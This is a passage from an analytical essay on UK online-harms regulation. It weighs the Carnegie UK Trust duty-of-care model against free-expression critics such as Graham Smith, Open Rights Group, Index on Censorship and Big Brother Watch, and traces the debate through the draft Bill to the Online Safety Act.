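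Woods and Perrin's treatment of Article 10 has a related gap. They explained that any limit on expression must be "prescribed by law", serve a legitimate aim and be proportionate. For their own proposal, they discussed the aim and proportionality but not whether the duty was precise enough to be law. They later noted that research on harm would help to clarify operators' obligations, but Smith was asking about users.

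### Precaution and foresight

Woods and Perrin's use of the precautionary principle made the boundary of harm even less certain. They meant the principle to guide only the regulator, and said that companies' obligation still depended on what was reasonable and foreseeable.

Their example was advice from the UK's Chief Medical Officers on screen time. Existing research showed no causal effect on young people's mental health, but the officers still thought a precautionary approach wise, provided it took account of the benefits. Under the Carnegie model, a regulator could add a harm to its code on evidence of that kind. Companies would then have to consider that harm, so the code would connect the two standards even though they are formally separate.

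In *A Lord Chamberlain for the internet?*, Smith accepted that the precautionary principle might suit pollution, but argued that applying it to speech amounts to prior restraint, the suppression of speech before an independent tribunal has found it unlawful. Woods and Perrin considered the principle moderate because it lets a risky activity continue under supervision and gives politicians less excuse to ban things in a panic. They describe the British version of the principle fairly, but a restriction on speech is harder to justify under Article 10 when the evidence is uncertain.

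### Does broadcasting show that it can work?

Ofcom's record shows that a regulator can apply a broad standard for years without the system collapsing. In 2021 Carnegie UK Trust said the courts had been content with Ofcom's process, citing the Free Speech Union's failed legal challenge to Ofcom's approach to broadcasts about Covid-19.

Smith replied that "individual speech is different". In the postscript to his marking of the White Paper, he cited *Reno v ACLU*, in which the US Supreme Court declined to give internet speech less constitutional protection. He recognised that American free-speech law was unfashionable in Britain, but thought the difference between a broadcaster and an individual should matter to any human rights court. Open Rights Group reached a similar view by comparing broadcasting with the press. It wrote that the usual justification for regulating broadcasters is that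 a few owners have great power over the opinions people hear, while governments leave the press alone because it is diverse. Social media users are more numerous and varied than newspapers, but a few powerful companies rank their posts, so the argument from concentrated power supports regulating the ranking more than the posts.

Broadcasters can also predict Ofcom's decisions more easily than a person posting from a phone, because they hold licences, must employ trained compliance staff, and can study past rulings on particular programmes. Under the Carnegie model, there would be no comparable rulings to study, since the regulator would stay out of individual cases. Woods and Perrin wrote that broadcasting's item-by-item approach would be "difficult to scale". They wanted to adopt broadcasting's broad standard without the case-by-case decisions that give it much of its meaning.

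Ofcom's *Addressing harmful online content* (2018) was also cautious, concluding that existing frameworks could not carry over wholesale to the online world. In a survey published alongside it, which Ofcom conducted with the Information Commissioner's Office, a quarter of adult internet users reported having experienced some harm online. Woods and Perrin cited the survey as evidence that harm can be measured. Smith noted that its list of "harmful things" included bad language. A survey can measure how many people have encountered the things on a list, but someone still has to decide what to include.

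Woods and Perrin hoped that such research would also help the system reflect current social norms. Open Rights Group had worried that the system would do this. It argued that where harm is hard to establish, a regulator is likely to fall back on what society finds offensive or unacceptable, and will struggle to defend unpopular speech even when there is little evidence against it.

### From one duty to several

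The government first changed its plan in February 2020, when it proposed that companies should decide what lawful material to allow adults to see, state their rules clearly and enforce them. In *Online Harms Deconstructed* (2020), an article for the technology-law society SCL, Smith compared the new text with the White Paper and found the description of harm unchanged. He also doubted that companies would be as free as they seemed. If the regulator could check whether their rules were "effective" in reducing harm, it might still press them to make some lawful content harder to find, which he thought would bring the plan closer to Carnegie's.

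The draft Bill of May 2021 replaced the single duty with separate duties for illegal content, children and adults. Smith described the new duties as more specific but "still highly abstract".

In its evidence of October 2021, Carnegie UK Trust opposed the division of harms as artificial. It argued that a framework based on whether content is criminal or merely harmful does not fit the way platforms spread abuse. It wanted a general duty to take reasonable steps against reasonably foreseeable harm, with ministers and Parliament indicating priorities early. Perrin had made the same case in person to the parliamentary committee examining the draft Bill, and he and his colleagues were preparing amendments. A general duty would have made the Bill simpler but would also have restored the breadth that Smith objected to.

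The Trust thought the duty concerning adults was too weak. It applied only to the largest platforms, which had to explain in their terms of service how they would deal with certain harmful content, and then do so consistently. Ministers would choose the priority categories but had not yet given even a provisional list. The Trust shared some of the critics' frustration at this, since nobody could properly examine the duty without knowing what content it covered.

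In late 2022 the government dropped the duties on content that was "legal but harmful" to adults. Michelle Donelan, then Culture Secretary, said she did not think it "morally right to censor speech online that is legal to say in person". Carnegie had argued against such a step a year earlier. It had urged MPs to consider what would happen if the law covered only crimes, pointed out that regulators often penalise conduct that is not criminal, and recommended a paper by the campaign group Hope Not Hate on the abuse the Bill would then not cover.

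Smith suggested in August 2022 that if Parliament wanted to restrict a kind of speech, it should write a clear and objective rule, even one that applied only to platforms. The Online Safety Act partly does this by naming content that encourages or promotes an eating disorder. It requires services to keep such content from children and requires the largest services to offer adults tools to avoid it. The woman with the 500-calorie diet would find this category more useful than "emotional harm", but she might still be unsure whether she was promoting a disorder or only a diet.

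## Would the duty lead platforms to remove lawful speech?

A platform may be unable to tell whether a post about dieting is harmful. If it keeps too many such posts, the regulator may decide that it took too little care and fine it heavily. If it deletes them, it loses a little traffic and annoys a few users, who can rarely do much about it. The critics concluded that platforms would usually delete, and that much of what they deleted would be lawful.

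Under the Carnegie model, the pressure to remove lawful speech would have come mainly from the measurement of harm. Suppose a company finds 1,000 doubtful posts, of which 100 are harmful. It could pay people to examine each post, but they would still miss some harmful ones. Or it could delete all 1,000. Its next figures would then show a fall in harm, and no one would have had to count the 900 harmless posts it also deleted.

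In its July 2019 response to the White Paper, Open Rights Group warned that companies would have a reason to remove lawful and even innocuous material if the regulator judged success by how much of a given type of content remained. The warning applies at least as well to the Carnegie model, which depended on repeated measurement.

Smith had made a related point about the model itself in October 2018, in a passage that Open Rights Group quotes on its wiki. Responding to Woods and Perrin's argument about external costs, he wrote that the duty would create an external cost of its own by suppressing legitimate speech, and that this cost would grow as the threshold for harm fell.

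Open Rights Group acknowledged that platforms can damage their reputations by censoring too much as well as too little, which gives them a reason to keep posts up. But this reputational risk protects a celebrity's post better than one by someone with few followers. The group wanted any harm-based scheme to count the damage that removal does to free expression. Woods and Perrin could have done this by adding wrongful removals to their template, and the company in the example would then have had 900 mistakes to report.

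### The campaign groups' evidence

Index on Censorship was most worried about the combination of a loosely defined duty, heavy fines and personal liability for managers. Joy Hyvarinen, its head of advocacy, said in Index's published discussion of the White Paper that a duty backed by fines creates "a very strong incentive for online platforms to remove and restrict content".

In its submission, Index on Censorship predicted that companies would use algorithms, which are poor at distinguishing a racist's slur from an anti-racist campaigner's quotation of it. It cited Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, under which Twitter had removed a journalist's tweet criticising the tabloid *Bild* and blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic*. These cases show that platforms make mistakes under such a law, though not how often. The German law allows fines of up to €50 million for failing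 to remove illegal content within 24 hours. Woods and Perrin proposed no such deadline, so the German experience is stronger evidence against a takedown regime than against their model.

Open Rights Group wrote that when a manufacturer tells an online marketplace that a listing infringes its patent, the marketplace removes the listing and leaves the two sides to settle the dispute. They rarely do, because a legal challenge costs too much, so the manufacturer gets the listing removed without having to prove infringement. Existing law gives platforms the same incentive to remove content, because they can become liable once someone has notified them that it is illegal.

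The group also predicted that companies would "over-correct in content removal and under-correct in user appeals". Restoring a post brings back the legal risk, whereas rejecting the appeal carries almost no risk for the company. The group suggested a counter-notice procedure, in which a user accepts legal responsibility for a post and the platform leaves it up unless the complainant goes to court. That could work for an alleged patent infringement, but it would not help the woman with the 500-calorie diet, because nobody could sue her and no court would rule on her post. For lawful material, the group wanted platforms to give reasons and offer an independent appeal.

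Open Rights Group also complained that the White Paper focused on the person who objects to a post and neglected the post's readers, who may have a right to see it. Letting the author appeal does not fully solve this, because readers seldom know that a post has been removed.

Big Brother Watch objected to giving companies the job at all. When the government confirmed its plans in February 2020, the group's director, Silkie Carlo, said they would "deputise private companies to police the internet" (Big Brother Watch, 2020). In its evidence on the draft Bill, Big Brother Watch (2021) pointed out that the proposed duties were unequal, because platforms would have to "minimise" illegal content but only "have regard to" free expression. A platform that followed the safeguards in Ofcom's safety codes would also count as having met its free-expression duty. The group gave the video of George Floyd's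 murder as an example of distressing material that the public needs to see.

Neither Index nor Open Rights Group opposed all regulation. If there had to be a regulator, both wanted it to supervise companies' processes rather than content. Woods and Perrin said they were proposing something close to this, so much of the disagreement depends on whether a duty of care can be limited to processes.

### Removal before a ruling

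Deleting a post because it might be unlawful also raises the problem of prior restraint, since no court has ruled on the post. Open Rights Group argued in *The DCMS Online Harms Strategy must 'design in' fundamental rights*, its reaction to the White Paper, that a duty to prevent harmful posts would push platforms towards upload filters. A platform cannot know in advance what harm a post will do, so it would have to screen every post.

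Smith applied the argument to illegal content in a February 2022 post excerpted by Inforrm. The draft Bill, he wrote, required platforms to remove posts without any independent decision that the posts were illegal. A platform needed only "reasonable grounds to believe" that they were. A month later he wrote that such a threshold "expressly bakes in over-removal of lawful content". A threshold of actual illegality would spare more lawful speech, but platforms would then have to decide what was illegal without the evidence a judge would have.

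Smith (2022) described the difficulty as a "triple bind" in *Online Safety Bill*, his submission to the MPs examining the Bill that May. Many offences depend on what the speaker intended or whether they had a reasonable excuse, and a platform usually cannot see either. Parliament could tell platforms to ignore those elements, but they would then remove ordinary lawful posts. It could tell platforms to consider them, but they would then have to guess. Or it could limit the duty to posts that are illegal on their face, but then it would make little sense for the Bill to include offences that depend on context. The government's reviewer of terrorism legislation had shown that, under the first option, the duty could catch someone who uploaded a photograph of Buckingham Palace if platforms assumed a terrorist intention and no defence.

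This is a strong argument against the Bill, but it applies less directly to the Carnegie model. Woods and Perrin would have asked companies to reduce the risk of harm without first deciding whether each post was a crime. Companies would still have had to judge what was harmful without a court, and harm is a looser test than criminality.

### Acting before deletion

Woods and Perrin replied that critics focused too much on deletion. In their April 2019 paper, they headed the chapter on their overall approach "system not content". Their earlier suggestions, which Open Rights Group reproduces, included tools that let users block material in advance, sub-groups with different tolerances for strong language, and reviews of whether a company's processes nudge people into behaving badly.

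In December 2019, Woods tested this reply against human rights law in Carnegie UK Trust's *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*. Introducing the paper in *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, Woods (2019) accepted that worries about free expression were likely to remain even under a scheme closer to her own than the government's. In the paper itself, she named none of the British critics but addressed their main concern. She divided online communication into creation, dissemination, engagement and deletion, and asked how far a measure at each stage would interfere with Article 10.

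At the creation stage, a platform might stop displaying like counts, which reward outrageous posts. Woods found it hard to see this as interfering with speech, because people can still write what they want. She considered upload filters much more serious, and more restrictive than takedown, because they act before anyone has seen the post. Software that matches images against a database of known child abuse material is easier to justify than software that analyses everything. She also quoted a United Nations expert's warning that algorithms cannot detect irony or judge cultural context. She and the campaign groups largely agreed about filters.

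On dissemination, which covers ranking and recommendation, Woods relied on the principle that the right to speak does not include a right to the largest possible audience. She cited a report that YouTube had halved the number of views misinformation received in the United States by favouring scientific claims with some supporting evidence.

For engagement, she discussed removing the retweet button, so that users would have to copy and paste a message to pass it on, and asking people whether they really want to post something that looks hurtful. Users could still share or post the message in either case. She also defended tools that let people block bullies, because nobody has a right to reach someone who does not want to listen.

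Woods accepted that free expression takes "centre stage" when platforms delete content. In her view, takedown would be a last resort but sometimes necessary, and both the author and the complainant should be able to appeal. She concluded that measures at all four stages could be compatible with human rights, depending on their context and safeguards.

The paper shows that a platform can do a lot before it deletes anything. It is less convincing on neutrality. Woods wrote that the changes, other than takedown, were unlikely to depend on particular items of content and could be called neutral between points of view. That is true of hiding like counts, but YouTube's change favoured some scientific claims over others. Although the change may well have been good, it required someone to decide which claims had evidence behind them.

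Human rights bind the state, so a user whose post is removed has to show that the state was responsible. Woods thought the state's responsibility would be less clear under the Carnegie model, because companies could choose how to meet the duty. A company could use a milder measure than deletion, but if it did delete a post, the user would find it harder to challenge the decision.

### Repeated posts about self-harm

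By 2021 the government was also making Woods and Perrin's argument. It told the parliamentary committee on the draft Bill that platforms would have less reason to remove marginal posts because the new duties concerned systems and Ofcom would not punish companies for individual mistakes. Smith (2021), in *The Draft Online Safety Bill*, could not see why this would only encourage platforms to leave posts up. A company would also go unpunished for wrongly deleting a single post.

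Smith then divided safety duties into three kinds. Some do not affect content, such as a duty to provide a reporting button. Others affect all content alike, such as a limit on how fast any post can spread. The rest apply to particular types of content. Smith accepted that a systemic duty would include the first two kinds but thought it would inevitably include the third as well.

His test case was Carnegie's example of repeated self-harm posts. Carnegie UK Trust's *Is the regime systemic?*, an analysis of the draft Bill, observes that a single lawful post about self-harm may do too little damage to trigger the safety duties, but a system that keeps sending such posts to the same person may cause serious harm. Carnegie attributed that harm to the system's design rather than to the individual posts.

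A company can limit repeated recommendations on every subject or only on harmful ones, and Smith wrote that "there is no escape from this dichotomy." Suppose an app recommends forty posts about self-harm to a teenager in one evening. If repetition is the danger, the company can limit how many posts on any one subject it recommends in a row. It then doesn't have to decide what is harmful, but someone who wants forty posts about chess or a war will also see fewer. If the company limits only self-harm posts, a person or program has to recognise them and decide whether a survivor's account of recovery counts.

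He was right that the second option requires a judgement about content, and a rule that treated chess like self-harm would be a poor safety measure. But the judgement can be fairly crude. The company can judge whether a post is about self-harm, which is easier than judging whether it is harmful, and the survivor's post stays online even if the app recommends it less. This still limits speech, though less than deletion would, because the survivor loses some readers, perhaps including people the post would have helped.

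Limits that apply to all content work better for some of Carnegie's other examples. The Trust described how Yorkshire Tea replied to a Twitter user who had criticised the company after its tea bags appeared in a photograph with Rishi Sunak. Many people shared the reply and tagged the user, whose account was temporarily inundated. This could have happened even if no single message was abusive. Twitter could have let the user switch off tags from strangers without judging what any of them had written.

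Carnegie's published arguments only partly answer Smith's point. In the same analysis, Carnegie UK Trust called types of content "essentially proxies" for types of risk. When the Bill reached Parliament in 2022, the Trust welcomed it as more clearly systems-based than the draft and repeated that regulation should address systems rather than individual items. But a company that uses content as a proxy for risk still has to identify the content. Woods conceded in 2019 that the duty is "inevitably" connected to content. Her argument that milder measures are easier to justify is a better reply than claiming that the duty avoids content altogether.

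Smith also cited the government's impact assessment for the draft Bill, in which extra content moderation was the largest expected compliance cost, at £1.7 billion over ten years. This is good evidence about the draft Bill, but the Carnegie model might have directed more of the spending towards design. Nobody costed that model in the same way.

### Could the speech go elsewhere?

In 2018 Woods and Perrin also responded to the fear of lost speech by writing that material one platform would not accept "may find a home elsewhere". Open Rights Group replied on its wiki that each platform has a different audience, and that both the speaker and the audience have rights. The regulator should therefore judge a restriction by its own effects and not excuse it because another site exists.

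How much a speaker loses by moving to another site depends on who they want to reach. Friends who like to insult each other about football can do so elsewhere. A patient who wants to warn others about a hospital needs to reach people who are not looking for her, so a small forum is a poor substitute for a network that half the town uses.

Woods's 2019 paper gives the original reply some legal support. She doubted that anyone could claim a right to use a particular platform, although Carnegie UK Trust's paper accepts that this might change if there were no alternative. She also noted that communities on Reddit and Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, already set very different rules. But by then the Carnegie duty also covered small sites.

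Small operators have less money for lawyers and moderators, and may find it easiest to ban a difficult subject or close. Index on Censorship suggested limiting the law to the largest platforms, as measured by user numbers. That would have exempted the alternative sites, but also brought back the gap in children's protection that had made Woods and Perrin drop their own threshold.

### Private messages and large groups

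Woods and Perrin kept one-to-one messages outside their model but included large or public groups. Many critics also wanted to protect private conversation, but were less sure where it ends. Index on Censorship wanted to exclude all private communications because campaigners and activists depend on them. Open Rights Group welcomed the White Paper's promise not to regulate private communications, but warned that group size alone would not be enough to define what is private. For example, a tenants' association with 300 members may be more private than a chat among twenty strangers.

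The draft Bill of 2021 covered private messaging services, including one-to-one messages. It would have let Ofcom order companies to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages, and terrorist material in public ones. Big Brother Watch warned that this could lead to client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's device before it is encrypted. The group overstated the power when it said that companies would have to scan for potential "harm" in general, because the clause it quoted covered only those two kinds of material. It made the sounder point that a scanning tool built for one purpose creates a security weakness that criminals might exploit and governments might later use for something else.

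The dispute continued as the Bill went through Parliament. Horten (2023) complained in *Who's Checking on Your Chats in Private Online Spaces?*, a briefing for Open Rights Group, that the government had included private chats "surreptitiously", although Big Brother Watch had found the draft clear on this point two years earlier. EFF, an American digital rights group, told the Lords in a joint briefing with Open Rights Group, Index and Wikimedia UK that algorithms would remove private messages without understanding their context.

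None of this follows from the Carnegie model for one-to-one messages. Large encrypted groups are a harder case. A company could limit the size of a group, or how often people can forward a message, without reading anything, which is a good example of systemic regulation. But the model also required companies to measure harm by sampling, which they cannot do with messages they cannot read. They would have had to rely on users' reports or weaken the encryption.

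### From the Bill to the Act

Ofcom faced the same question when it drafted guidance under the Online Safety Act. In its response to the drafts, Big Brother Watch complained that Ofcom had not distinguished large encrypted group chats from open discussion forums. The organisation feared that services would have to scan these chats if Ofcom treated them as public.

Big Brother Watch was less critical of some other parts of the drafts. Ofcom did not propose scanning encrypted private messages at that stage, and its moderation rules applied to illegal content only once a service was aware of it, which reduced the danger of prior restraint. But the group expected that targets for the speed of moderation would lead to rushed decisions, and that automated searches for words associated with fraud would catch lawful posts. In a later response, it noted that Ofcom's power to require scanning technology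 still extended to private messaging. The group's predictions concerned rules that Ofcom had yet to finalise, so they are not evidence of how much lawful speech platforms have removed since the main duties took effect in 2025.

Even a clear case of over-removal under the Act would not necessarily count against Woods and Perrin's model. If a platform deletes a lawful joke because it resembles a crime, the likely cause is the Act's requirement that platforms judge illegality, which the model did not include. Any scanning of one-to-one messages would also result from the Act rather than the model.

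Big Brother Watch predicted in 2021 that the draft Bill would make platforms either verify users' ages, which would require adults to hand over more personal information, or moderate the whole site as if for children, which would cut adults off from lawful material. The Carnegie model would have created a similar choice because, under it, a general service open to children was expected to tolerate very little harm. The model let companies choose their own solution, but Woods accepted that the state might require age verification in some contexts, such as pornography.

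Small forums present a similar difficulty. The government estimated that about 80 per cent of the UK services covered by the Bill were businesses with fewer than ten staff, according to Smith's retrospective for Inforrm. Volunteers who close a forum because the Act, at almost 250 pages, is too complex for them might have coped with the thirty clauses that Woods and Perrin had in mind, but those who do not want to answer to a regulator at all would probably have closed theirs under that model too.

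The Carnegie model could have restricted lawful speech between adults more than the Online Safety Act does. The government dropped the proposed duties on "legal but harmful" material for adults. Big Brother Watch's *Save Free Speech Online!* counts this as a victory for campaigners, although the group still objects that the Act gives state backing to platforms' own terms. Woods and Perrin's general duty would have kept "legal but harmful" material within the regulator's reach. Companies would have had milder tools than deletion, but could have applied them to a wider range of lawful speech.
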